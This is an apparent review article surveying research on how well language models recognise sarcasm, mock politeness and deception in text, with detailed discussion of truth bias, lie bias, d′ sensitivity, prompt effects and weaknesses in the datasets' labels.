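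Observers' labels matched speakers' labels better when the speaker's annoyance and sarcasm were both high or both low. Jang and Frassinelli then tested four small chat models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. ("3B" means 3 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) When annoyance and sarcasm were both high or both low, all four models' labels matched the speakers' better than the observers'. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an F-score of 0.70 against the speakers' labels. When one was high and the other low, the models did worse and no longer matched the speakers better than the observers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 against both sets of labels, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.36.

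Jang and Frassinelli suggest that chat models take the speaker's perspective by default. When they asked the two 3B models to predict what an onlooker named Sarah would say, agreement with observers didn't improve, and the models' explanations still focused on the speaker's feelings. But the observer labels are averages, which are less informative when observers disagree. The models scored lower on replies that divided the observers, and the drop was larger against observer labels than against speaker labels. Observer disagreement could therefore explain some of the models' apparent preference for speakers.

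The models may have done worse on mismatched replies because they used a shortcut, such as ignoring the reply and judging only whether Steve was being annoying. That shortcut would usually be right when annoyance and sarcasm went together, and usually wrong when they didn't. Giving the models the speaker's annoyance rating reliably helped only Qwen2.5 3B.

People also missed the sarcasm in "Malaysian and then a gig", so a low score on these replies doesn't show that a model is bad at inferring intent. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones most people use, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

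### Older sarcasm detectors

Before chat models, researchers usually trained a small classifier on texts labelled as sarcastic or not. Oprea and Magdy tested several of the best classifiers on their own dataset of tweets, whose writers had said whether they were being sarcastic. The classifiers had F-scores as high as 0.874 on older datasets, but none scored above 0.364 on these tweets.

The best of them looked for words in a tweet that clash with each other. It caught 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic, which is the same kind of error that chat models made about Amy. Human annotators missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they took to be sarcastic weren't meant that way.

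In 2024, Jang and Frassinelli cited a fall in F-score from 0.75 to 0.33 when classifiers trained on observer labels were tested on author labels. The labels may not explain all of this fall, because their own experiments suggest that changing the dataset also matters a great deal. They trained three older, non-chat language models on four collections of sarcasm. One of them, RoBERTa, scored 0.80 on online debate posts after training on other such posts, but only 0.39 to 0.54 on the other collections. People are sarcastic in different ways in different places. The debate posts were hostile, the tweets were often self-deprecating, and the conversations with Steve were mostly friendly teasing. Training on all the collections together didn't solve the problem.

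The conversations with Steve allow a cleaner comparison because most of the texts have usable labels from both speakers and observers. Models trained and scored on speaker labels did only 0.03 to 0.05 worse than models trained and scored on observer labels. Speakers' intentions are therefore somewhat harder to predict than observers' impressions, but the difference is far too small to explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.33.

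### Judging interpretations of a sarcastic scene

A yes-or-no label leaves out most of what a listener understands from a sarcastic remark, such as whom it was aimed at and why. Deo, Sanders and Van Durme (2025) tested this with scenes from the sitcom *Friends* in *SocialNLI*. They chose 243 dialogues containing sarcasm or irony and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 write inferences about them, some deliberately poor. People then scored 1,400 of these inferences from "0% true" to "100% true". The scores measure how plausible an inference about the scene is, not how plausible the characters' statements are.

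The researchers didn't simply ask models for the same score. Each model wrote one argument that the inference was true and another that it was false, and rated how likely each argument was. If s₊ is the rating of the argument in favour and s₋ the rating of the argument against, the final score is:

s₊(1 − s₋) ÷ [s₊(1 − s₋) + (1 − s₊)s₋]

Ratings of 0.8 in favour and 0.4 against, for example, give 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86.

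GPT-4o's scores had the highest correlation with people's, at only 0.153, and DeepSeek-V3's correlation was negative (−0.137). But these figures probably understate how well the models interpreted the scenes. People scored most of the inferences as likely, with an average of 0.86, so models had to reproduce fairly small differences to correlate well. Deo and colleagues also collected few repeat judgements, so some of those differences may just reflect who did the scoring. A model could also interpret a scene correctly but be bad at rating its own arguments.

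A second experiment supports this last possibility. People checked the explanations for factual accuracy and accepted 80.4% of GPT-4o's, 85.2% of those from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 92.6% of those written by people. The check covered only 27 inferences, but the gap between models and people is much smaller than the correlations suggest.

### Sarcasm in other varieties of English

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of English speakers. The UK and the US accounted for 97% of the people who gave Oprea and Magdy their tweets. Oprea and Magdy also describe an earlier study by Aditya Joshi and colleagues, in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. The Indian annotators disagreed more with the Americans than annotators from the same country did with each other. They also disagreed more among themselves than the Americans did, so they were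 probably less sure.

According to *The Register Gap* (2026), switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark a remark as sarcastic in Nigerian public discussion. Someone could understand every word and still miss the sarcasm. Tests built only from Standard English can't measure whether models notice the switch, so models that score well on them may still miss sarcasm from Nigerian users.

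### What the newest models can do

Obvious sarcasm is now easy for capable models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 had outscored people on a set of irony tests by 2024. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, 46 kinds of test adapted mainly from psychology. Most scores on the tests of non-literal meaning were between 80% and 95%.

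Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models classify 1,000 invented social media posts about research, using five categories that included sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of the reference labels. Llama 3.2 3B matched only 4% of the labels on the hard sarcastic posts, so model size still matters. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. This removed the disputed cases, so the high scores partly measure agreement with other models.

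Subtler cases remain difficult. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tested mock politeness, in which a speaker attacks someone in courteous language, using the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on being "truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days". Most of the court knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited the rival, so the compliment implies that the child isn't his. The Empress understands the insult, but a less astute consort hears only praise, so a reader has to keep track of how several people understand the same remark.

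| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the speaker's real intent (four options) | 51.0% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| Choose what a named listener privately concludes (four options) | 50.4% | 51.7% | 79.6% |
| Describe how each listener reacts | 39.0% | 49.5% | 58.4% |
| Classify the remark as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude | 63.2% | 59.4% | 89.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better at identifying the speaker's intent, at 76.2%. Scores have risen a lot since GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model that Guo and colleagues tested, so their finding that models confuse lying with irony may be out of date. GPT-6 Astra also scored 89.6% on separating real from mock politeness, which suggests that newer models are much better at naming what a speaker is doing, but that task didn't test whether they can tell irony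 from lying.

Some of the remaining errors may be interpretations that other careful viewers would share, because the correct answers come from one commentator's close reading of the drama in a long video series. Kang and colleagues found support for about two-thirds of these answers in a podcast or the original novel. Models may also get some answers right through prior exposure to the drama. When the researchers changed the characters' names but kept the dialogue the same, Qwen3.8-Max's score on a subset of the questions fell from 67.9% to 58.2%.

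When Kang and colleagues added a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt, all three models they tested scored lower, by 4.6 to 15.8 points. A similar prompt had helped in a smaller Chinese test in *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026), and summaries of Grice's theory helped models with implicature. The definition may have made the models too quick to classify remarks as hidden insults, but Kang and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

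Training on the commentator's explanations worked much better, raising the score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the drama's multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 67.0%. Little of this improvement carried over to tweets labelled by their authors. On single tweets, the model's F-score for sarcasm rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. It did far better when it saw a sarcastic tweet next to the author's own sincere rewording and had to say which was which, scoring 82% before the training and 86% after. The sincere version shows what the author meant, which a reader who sees only the original tweet has to infer.

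## How well do models detect lies, and do they believe too readily?

Unlike a sarcastic speaker, a liar tries to leave no clues. A reader with only the text may have little evidence of the lie besides the liar's choice of words.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of lie detection. If half of the messages in a test are lies, a judge who believes everything gets 50%, and so does one who believes nothing. Researchers therefore also report three other figures:

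- Truth bias is the share of all messages that the judge calls honest. When half of them really are honest, a figure above 50% means that the judge believes too readily, and a figure below 50% means that the judge has a lie bias.
- Truth accuracy is the share of honest messages that the judge classifies correctly.
- Deception accuracy is the share of deceptive messages that the judge classifies correctly.

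### Why people believe each other

People tend to have a truth bias. According to truth-default theory, proposed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine in 2014, they assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists some typical triggers, such as a hidden goal, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Assuming honesty saves effort and is usually correct, because most of what people say is honest.

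Laboratory tests remove this advantage by making about half of the messages lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known review that puts human accuracy at about 54%. Police officers are not significantly more accurate. Accuracy can reach about 70% when judges use structured methods, such as scoring a statement for particular kinds of detail or questioning the speaker strategically.

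### Early chatbots believed nearly everything

Early chat models judged statements true more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and from three chatbots based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA. Truth bias, the share of statements judged true, was 59% to 64% for people, depending on the prompt, and 67% to 99% for the chatbots. GPT-4 also did not raise the possibility of deception when not asked about it.

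The chatbots' highest figure came from a neutral question about whether the writer was lying, which led them to catch only 1% of the lies. Mentioning that the text might be deceptive raised the share of lies caught to 5%, and telling them that half of the texts were deceptive raised it to 45%. Evidently they were able to call a text deceptive but needed a strong reason to do so.

### Do reasoning models believe less?

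In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) repeated the test on eight newer models, using 200 hotel reviews from a collection that Myle Ott and colleagues published in 2011. Half were real reviews from travel websites, and paid writers had invented the other half. Each model judged the reviews under three prompts similar to the earlier ones, for a total of 4,800 judgements.

Barkett and colleagues mainly compared three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) and an ordinary model from the same company. Truth bias, the tendency to assume honesty, averaged 59.33% in the reasoning models and 71.00% in the ordinary ones. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts this tendency.

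The evidence that reasoning models have a lower truth bias is thin. In the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model R1 had a much higher truth bias than the ordinary V3 (79% against 55%). The averages also leave out two of the eight models, the reasoning model o4-mini (89%) and the ordinary model GPT-3.5 Turbo (42%). Including them reverses the result, giving 67% for reasoning models and 64% for the others. Differences between individual models are much larger than any general effect of reasoning.

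The reasoning models were not clearly more trusting than people. Their rate of 59.33% is at the bottom of the human range in the earlier study, although the people in that study also judged other kinds of text.

### More suspicion without more insight

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o3 look very different in this test. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 54.5% and a truth bias of 94.5%. For 100 honest and 100 deceptive reviews, this means 109 correct answers and 189 reviews called honest. If a is the number of honest reviews that it judged correctly and b the number of deceptive ones, then:

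- a + b = 109
- a + (100 − b) = 189

GPT-4.1 believed 99 of the honest reviews and caught only 10 of the fakes. The model o3 believed 75 of the honest reviews and caught 59 of the fakes, for an accuracy of 67%.

That apparent improvement could come from distinguishing lies from truth more accurately, or just from being more suspicious of everybody. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates these possibilities, as it did for irony. Here, H is the share of deceptive reviews that the model flags, and F is the share of honest reviews that it wrongly flags.

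- GPT-4.1: d′ = z(0.10) − z(0.01) = −1.28 + 2.33 ≈ 1.0
- o3: d′ = z(0.59) − z(0.25) = 0.23 + 0.67 ≈ 0.9

On these figures, o3 was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling fake reviews from real ones. The main difference was that o3 called reviews deceptive on less evidence.

GPT-4.1's d′ is fragile because the model wrongly flagged only one honest review. Two such errors would have lowered it to 0.8, and three to 0.6.

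| Prompt | GPT-4.1: truth / deception accuracy | GPT-4.1: d′ | o3: truth / deception accuracy | o3: d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 99% / 10% | 1.0 | 75% / 59% | 0.9 |
| Text might be deceptive | 98% / 12% | 0.9 | 74% / 75% | 1.3 |
| Half are deceptive | 97% / 27% | 1.3 | 74% / 60% | 0.9 |

Neither GPT-4.1 nor o3 is consistently ahead, and both average a little over 1.0. The comparison depends on only a few false alarms by GPT-4.1, but it gives no sign that o3 is much more sensitive.

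A lower threshold for suspicion catches more fake reviews but also flags more honest ones. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 flagged 11 reviews, 10 of them correctly, while o3 flagged 84, 59 of them correctly. A website that deleted every flagged review would lose 25 honest ones with o3 and only one with GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 would leave 90 of the 100 fakes in place.

An accuracy close to chance can therefore hide real sensitivity. If honest and deceptive messages are equally common, the best accuracy a judge can reach is Φ(d′ ÷ 2), where Φ reverses z by turning a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1.0 would allow 69% if the evidence follows normal curves. GPT-4.1 fell well short of this because its threshold was so high. People in Markowitz and Hancock's study had a similar accuracy, 53% with the neutral prompt, but mostly because they lacked sensitivity. Their average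 accuracies for honest and deceptive messages imply a d′ of only about 0.1.

A prompt can change how well a model tells lies from truth, as well as its threshold for calling something a lie. When the prompt mentioned possible deception, the truth bias of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 66.5% to 29%. Its accuracy also fell, from 69.5% to 59.5%, and its d′ roughly halved, from 1.2 to 0.6. The warning led Claude to label many more honest reviews as fake without helping it tell honest reviews from fake ones.

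Barkett and colleagues interpret high accuracy on truthful statements combined with low accuracy on deceptive ones as sycophancy, but believing a stranger's hotel review is different from agreeing with the user.

### When models suspect nearly everyone

Models can also have a strong lie bias. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was given video or audio recordings of people and judged whether they were lying. Some speakers were students denying that they had cheated in a trivia game, and others were describing their feelings about friends.

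News coverage of the study highlighted an accuracy of 85.8% on lies and 19.5% on truths. These figures are correct, but they come from one of the experiments (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*), a short interrogation (Cohen, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*). With equal numbers of honest and lying speakers, a judge with these scores would call 83% of them liars and be right 53% of the time. Its d′ would be 0.2, so nearly all of its success at catching lies would come from calling most speakers liars.

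Gemini did the opposite with statements about friends, calling 71.7% of them honest, according to the study's preprint. Its accuracy was also highest on these statements, at 57.7%. Telling it to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student sometimes changed how often it called statements lies, but did not make it meaningfully more accurate.

The most worrying result came from longer interviews about cheating. Gemini scored about 43%, and only 15.9% when lies were as rare as they are in real life. People judge these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time, so Gemini's low scores evidently don't come from a lack of usable clues to the speaker's intent.

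The lie bias counts against any claim that chat models generally tend to believe speakers, but it doesn't rule out the reliance on plausibility that Velutharambath and colleagues proposed. A model might treat anyone interrogated for cheating as probably guilty, regardless of how that person answers. Judging plausibility would then produce trust in one setting and suspicion in another.

### Changing the theory changes the verdict

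Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash also swing between trust and suspicion. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews about cheating. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs the model also received six passages from the research literature on that theory. The models made 39,200 judgements in total.

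Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as people's. Depending on the theory, average accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but truth bias ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Truth bias was highest with truth-default theory and lowest with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others could check and liars avoid them. Without the passages, truth bias varied almost as widely, from 35.2% to 88.2%, so a short summary of the theory was enough to change how models judged.

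Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories mostly gave models a rule to use when they lacked good evidence. Their results for hotel reviews support this. The table below gives four of the theories, without the extra passages. The leakage approach relies on signs of hidden emotion, which text mostly lacks. Under "details and complications", a richer, messier account is a sign of honesty.

| Theory in the prompt | Reviews judged honest | Accuracy | d′ |
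| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth-default theory | 98% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Leakage approach | 83% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Verifiability approach | 57% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Details and complications | 50% | 71% | 1.1 |

The d′ values come from the four models' combined answers. Accuracy varied by 20 points but sensitivity hardly changed, and the other three theories also gave a d′ between 0.9 and 1.3. The figure for truth-default theory again depends on a single false alarm, this time among 400 judgements of honest reviews. But the pattern matches the comparison between GPT-4.1 and o3. Models can tell these real and fake reviews apart to some extent, and the prompt largely determines whether they use that ability.

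For opinions about friends, however, d′ was 0.1 both with truth-default theory and with details and complications. Sensitivity was so low that a better threshold could hardly have helped.

The lie bias appeared again in the cheating interviews. Under four of the theories, including the leakage approach, models judged 83% to 92% of hotel reviews honest but only 25% to 36% of the statements in one set of interviews. Of those 112 interviewees, 94 were telling the truth. The models and theories were the same, so the difference must come from the material, either from the accusation itself or from the way people talk when they deny something.

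The overall accuracy figures need careful interpretation because 59.4% of the 700 statements were honest. A program that always answered "honest" would have beaten the average for every theory. Truth-default theory came second with 57.9%, but mainly because it encouraged models to answer "honest". Averaging its accuracy on honest and deceptive statements removes this advantage and gives 51%, compared with 60% for details and complications.

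### What hotel reviews can show

Much of this evidence comes from the same hotel reviews. Different groups of people wrote the honest and deceptive ones, and for different reasons. A judge could therefore tell the reviews apart by recognising the style of paid writers, without detecting dishonesty.

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports that words such as "Chicago" and "hotel" are typical of the fake reviews in this collection, while "bathroom", "floor" and "quiet" are typical of the real ones. Some of these clues may be useful elsewhere, since a person who never stayed at a hotel can't easily describe its bathroom. But "Chicago" is prominent partly because the collection covers hotels in that city.

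Models can learn to use such clues much better through training than from a prompt. Miah and colleagues trained the older model RoBERTa on part of the collection, and it classified 88.1% of the remaining reviews correctly. GPT-4o, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, scored 74.5%. RoBERTa may have learned more about lying, or only more about how the two groups of writers differ.

The opinions about friends avoid this problem because the same people gave both honest and dishonest ones. GPT-4o scored only 55.7% on the transcripts, while the trained RoBERTa scored 67.9%. The wording therefore seems to contain some evidence of dishonesty, which GPT-4o mostly missed.

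GPT-4o did best on court testimony, with 79.6%, but the labels are weak. The dataset counts testimony as deceptive if the trial ended in a guilty verdict, and as truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. A verdict is a jury's or judge's conclusion, so it is closer to an observer label than to a record of what the speaker believed. A model could score well by guessing who would be convicted. The dataset also has only 121 clips, some from the same speakers, so an example in the prompt may have come from the same trial as the clip being judged.

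The hotel reviews have been public since 2011, so models may also have seen them in training, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the collection is too small a part of the training data to matter, but they didn't test this. GPT-4.1 caught only 10 of the 100 fakes, so it clearly wasn't recalling the correct labels. Still, the real reviews had also appeared on popular websites, and a model might be more inclined to trust text it has seen before. Research papers about the collection also describe how its fakes differ from its real reviews, which could help a model spot the fakes. Using reviews written after the models' training ended would avoid both problems.

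### A ceiling of about 75%?

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) is the largest overview of automatic lie detection from text. It combines results from 289 research reports, covering 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. Their average accuracy was 74.4% after adjustment for unequal numbers of honest and deceptive texts. Most of these classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the kind of text they would judge, but GPT-4.1 and o3 had no such examples.

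Large language models' estimated accuracy in detecting lies was 1.2 points below that of simple statistical classifiers such as logistic regression. Smaller language models like RoBERTa did 3.5 points better than the simple classifiers, perhaps because researchers usually trained the smaller models for the task but mostly just prompted the large ones.

This comparison provides little evidence about current models. Loconte and colleagues finished searching for studies in March 2025, and only 12 of the reports in the comparison used large language models. They also had difficulty separating the effects of different research choices in their statistical analysis. For datasets whose labels came from weak evidence, such as readers' impressions, the analysis predicted an accuracy of 12.8%, far below chance. Loconte and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable, and a difference of 1.2 points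 from the same analysis also deserves caution.

Their criticism of the labels is more important. Only 36 of the 289 reports, or 12.5%, used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, for example because participants described a video that the researchers had also seen. Another 38% told participants to lie or be honest and trusted them to comply. But people told to be honest may include false details, and people told to lie often draw on real experiences. A further 26% inferred deception from sources such as a verdict or an annotator's opinion.

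Such labels can make classifiers look better or worse than they are. Loconte and colleagues estimate that labels based on participants' instructions raise measured accuracy by about 6 points compared with verifiable statements, possibly because the instructions produce unusually clear contrasts. Testing a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on lowers accuracy by about 5 points. The hotel reviews alone appear in a quarter of the reports.

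Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, partly because structured methods applied by hand reach about the same level. That similarity is some evidence for a ceiling, but an average over many datasets can't establish one, because some texts probably contain no trace of the lie while others contain a contradiction that any careful reader could catch. The ceiling also applies only to judging a statement largely by its wording. A judge who can check the claim, question the speaker or compare several statements has much more evidence.

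### Finding liars over several rounds

Recent models do better in a setting that provides more of this evidence. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them on a simplified version of Avalon, a game in which three "Good" players try to identify two "Evil" ones. In each round, a small team goes on a quest. Each member secretly plays a "pass" or "fail" card, and a single "fail" card makes the quest fail. Good players always play "pass", while Evil players may play "fail" or play "pass" to avoid suspicion. The players then discuss what happened.

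The model played as a Good player and had to name the two Evil players among the other four. Random guessing would succeed in one game out of six (16.7%). Over 25 games, Claude Opus 5.5 got both names right 18 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12 times. With so few games, the ranking is uncertain, but all four did much better than chance.

The test avoids two problems with the hotel reviews. The rules determine who is trying to deceive, and because there are always two Evil players, a model gains nothing by trusting or suspecting everybody. However, a model can also use quest results to identify Evil players without reading intent from language. If the model's own character went on a quest with one other player and the quest failed, that player must be Evil. Saad and colleagues found that quest results alone identified both Evil players in only 12 of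 the 250 games in their full collection, but less conclusive results can still narrow the choice.

Deception in the players' dialogue may also be easier to detect than real deception. Other language models wrote the dialogue from instructions that gave each player a tactic, such as making a false accusation, and a level of skill. The least skilled liars were supposed to give themselves away, for instance by contradicting themselves.

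Results on machine-written games may not carry over to games between people. Saad and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the machine-written games, and its best version matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the 25 test games. On 20 games between people, that version named exactly the right two players only 35% of the time. The untrained model did so 20% of the time with the same prompt and 40% with a different one. Saad and colleagues didn't report how the larger models did on the human games.

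## Do models mistake factual plausibility for honesty?

When a model labels a message honest, it may be assessing the writer's honesty or only how plausible the claim sounds. Most lie-detection tests can't separate the two, because the lies in them are usually false statements. Separating them requires a measure of plausibility and texts in which honest writers are often wrong and dishonest writers are often right.

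### Two ways to measure plausibility

One way is to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. The model divides a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token w a probability based on the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms gives a score for the sentence:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The other way is to ask the model directly whether the sentence is plausible.

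The raw probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide to plausibility by itself, because rare words and extra length also lower it. It also measures how likely people are to write something, whereas plausibility depends on how likely an event is in the world, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) puts it. People often don't write down what everyone knows. Researchers therefore usually compare two nearly identical sentences that differ in plausibility.

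In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested whether base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, give the more plausible of two sentences a higher score. The table shows how often they did, and how often people rated that sentence higher.

| Sentence pair | Base models | Tuned models | People |
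| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | 93–97% | 93–94% | 100% |
| "The actor won the award" / "The actor won the battle" | 91–93% | 91–93% | 99% |
| "The nanny tutored the boy" / "The boy tutored the nanny" | 71–82% | 71–74% | 95% |

Instruction tuning made little difference, except that it lowered Mistral's score on pairs like the last one from 82% to 73%.

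Direct questions gave much less consistent results. On the same pairs, the tuned Mistral picked the more plausible sentence 84% of the time when given both and asked to answer "1" or "2". When given one sentence at a time, along with a definition of plausibility, it did no better than chance. Falcon and MPT were at chance with every question Kauf and colleagues tried. A model's probabilities can therefore distinguish plausible from implausible sentences even when its answers do not.

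The probabilities also respond to context. "The girl had a little beak" is odd alone but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." All six models gave words like "beak" a higher probability after a relevant sentence than after an irrelevant one in 90% to 99% of cases. The score for the whole sentence rose less reliably, in 76% to 84% of cases.

Newer studies are less favourable. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that models often fail to distinguish impossible events from unusual ones, and that a word related to the topic can make an impossible sentence look likely. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested Turkish sentences with an ambiguity similar to that in "the grandson of the judge who starts school tomorrow", where the grandson is more likely to be starting school. Making one reading more plausible raised the share of Turkish speakers who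 chose it by 38.9 percentage points. The effect on three language models was much weaker, and in one of them it was reversed.

So a model that judged plausibility instead of intent would be using a measure that it often gets right but sometimes gets badly wrong.

### Arguing for what you don't believe

The texts come from the study that proposed the alignment explanation. Velutharambath and colleagues built three collections, together called DEFABEL, around what they call belief-based deception. They count a text as deceptive if it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is true. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat is honest when arguing that it is flat and deceptive when arguing that it is round.

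The researchers started with 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They collected belief ratings from 151 people and kept the 30 topics on which people disagreed most, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps and whether sharks can get cancer.

| | First German collection | Second German collection | English collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
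| Honest texts | 388 | 484 | 402 |
| Deceptive texts | 643 | 484 | 402 |
| When writers reported their beliefs | After writing | Before and after | Before and after |
| What they argued for | One fixed version of each statement | Both a statement they believed and its counterpart | Both a statement they believed and its counterpart |

In the first collection, writers got instructions such as "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion." They reported their own beliefs only after finishing all their texts, and by then some may have talked themselves into the assigned view.

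The two later collections were designed to prevent this. Each writer saw ten statements in five opposing pairs and chose the one they believed most strongly. They then confirmed the belief, gave reasons for it, and wrote one argument for the statement and one for the opposing statement, in random order. To raise the stakes, the instructions offered a bonus for convincing arguments and stated that the texts would appear in a public forum.

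In the first collection, honesty and accuracy are only loosely related. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, give the counts:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement is true | 159 | 217 |
| Statement is false | 229 | 426 |

A judge who knew every fact and called true statements honest and false ones deceptive would correctly classify 41% of the honest texts and 66% of the deceptive ones. The average is 54%, barely better than guessing.

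The later collections don't guarantee this separation. Each writer argued for both sides, so a perfect fact-checker would be right about exactly the writers whose chosen belief was true. If 80% of them chose a true statement, the fact-checker would score 80%.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The first collection counts writers at the midpoint of the belief scale as deceptive, although having no opinion is different from disbelieving a statement. In the later collections, the paired statements don't always contradict each other. One pair is "There is a place on earth where it is always night" and "The sun never shines at the South Pole." A writer could easily believe both, and would then be honest in both texts.

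### Verdicts that follow the prompt

Velutharambath and colleagues first gave a simple prompt to four chat models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini). In it, they defined deception as intentional misrepresentation and added that intention matters more than factual accuracy, since authors may hold false beliefs. The models still labelled most texts honest. On the English test texts, they correctly identified 84% to 99% of the honest texts but only 4% to 15% of the deceptive ones.

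The researchers then dropped Qwen, the weakest model, and tried eight more elaborate prompts. A detailed one told models to look for things like internal contradictions and strategic framing. Three others added two honest and two deceptive examples, chosen at random or for their similarity to the text. Each of these four prompts also had a chain-of-thought version, which asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The researchers later tested some of the prompts on two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

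The table shows the results for the detailed prompt on the same English texts.

| Model | Truth / deception accuracy, no reasoning | Truth / deception accuracy, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 86% / 10% | 10% / 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% / 19% | 45% / 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% / 23% | 57% / 41% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 12% | 92% / 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92% / 12% | 84% / 16% |

If a model can't tell honest text from deceptive text, it will call the same share of each honest, so its accuracies on the two will add up to about 100%. All ten pairs here add up to between 94% and 109%. With reasoning, Mistral went from calling nearly all the text honest to calling almost none of it honest, but got no better at telling which was deceptive. The larger models kept their truth bias with or without reasoning.

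The best F-scores on the three collections were between 0.53 and 0.57, where guessing would get about 0.50. Each is the average of the F-scores for spotting honest texts and for spotting deceptive texts. This small lead could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini scored the 0.57 on 192 German texts, and about one random guesser in 40 would do as well on that many. The researchers tried more than 20 combinations of model and prompt, so one such result is unsurprising.

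One reported score is much higher, at 0.73, but only because Mistral labelled every text in the first German collection deceptive. Most of these texts were deceptive, so the F-score is 0.73 for deceptive texts and zero for honest ones, which makes the true average 0.36.

### Camels and their humps

Each model also had to explain its verdict. Four English texts about camels, which Velutharambath and colleagues reproduce with Mistral's explanations, cover every combination of honesty and accuracy:

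| Text | Did the writer believe it? | Mistral's verdict | Mistral's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humps store fat | Yes | Honest | The information is accurate |
| Humps store fat | No | Honest | The information is correct |
| Humps store water | Yes | Honest | The explanation is clear and accurate |
| Humps store water | No | Honest | The author is stating a fact and correcting a misconception |

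The explanations are mostly about camels when they should be about the writers. Two add that there is no sign of intentional misrepresentation, which the prompt had asked about, but their only support for this is that the author is stating facts.

But Mistral didn't check facts very well either. Camels store fat in their humps, yet Mistral endorsed both claims. Velutharambath and colleagues describe this as parroting the author. Mistral seems to have treated a claim as accurate, and then its author as honest, because the argument was confident and coherent. The evidence here is four chosen examples, so it doesn't show how common this is.

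The researchers also grouped the short reasons that Mistral gave for its mistakes. With the simple prompt, it wrongly called 115 honest texts deceptive across the three collections, and in 98 of these cases (85%) the reason fell under misinformation or misrepresenting facts or science. (The published table lists these counts under missed deceptions, but the totals match the honest texts that Mistral flagged.) This is the clearest sign that Mistral confused being wrong with being dishonest. Its reasons for missing deceptive texts were more varied and included an honest tone, coherence, accurate claims and the expression of personal beliefs.

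A model's explanation doesn't necessarily show how it reached its verdict. The simple prompt asked for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards, so Mistral may have reached its verdict some other way and then justified it. "The facts are wrong" is an easy justification to give when a text makes factual claims.

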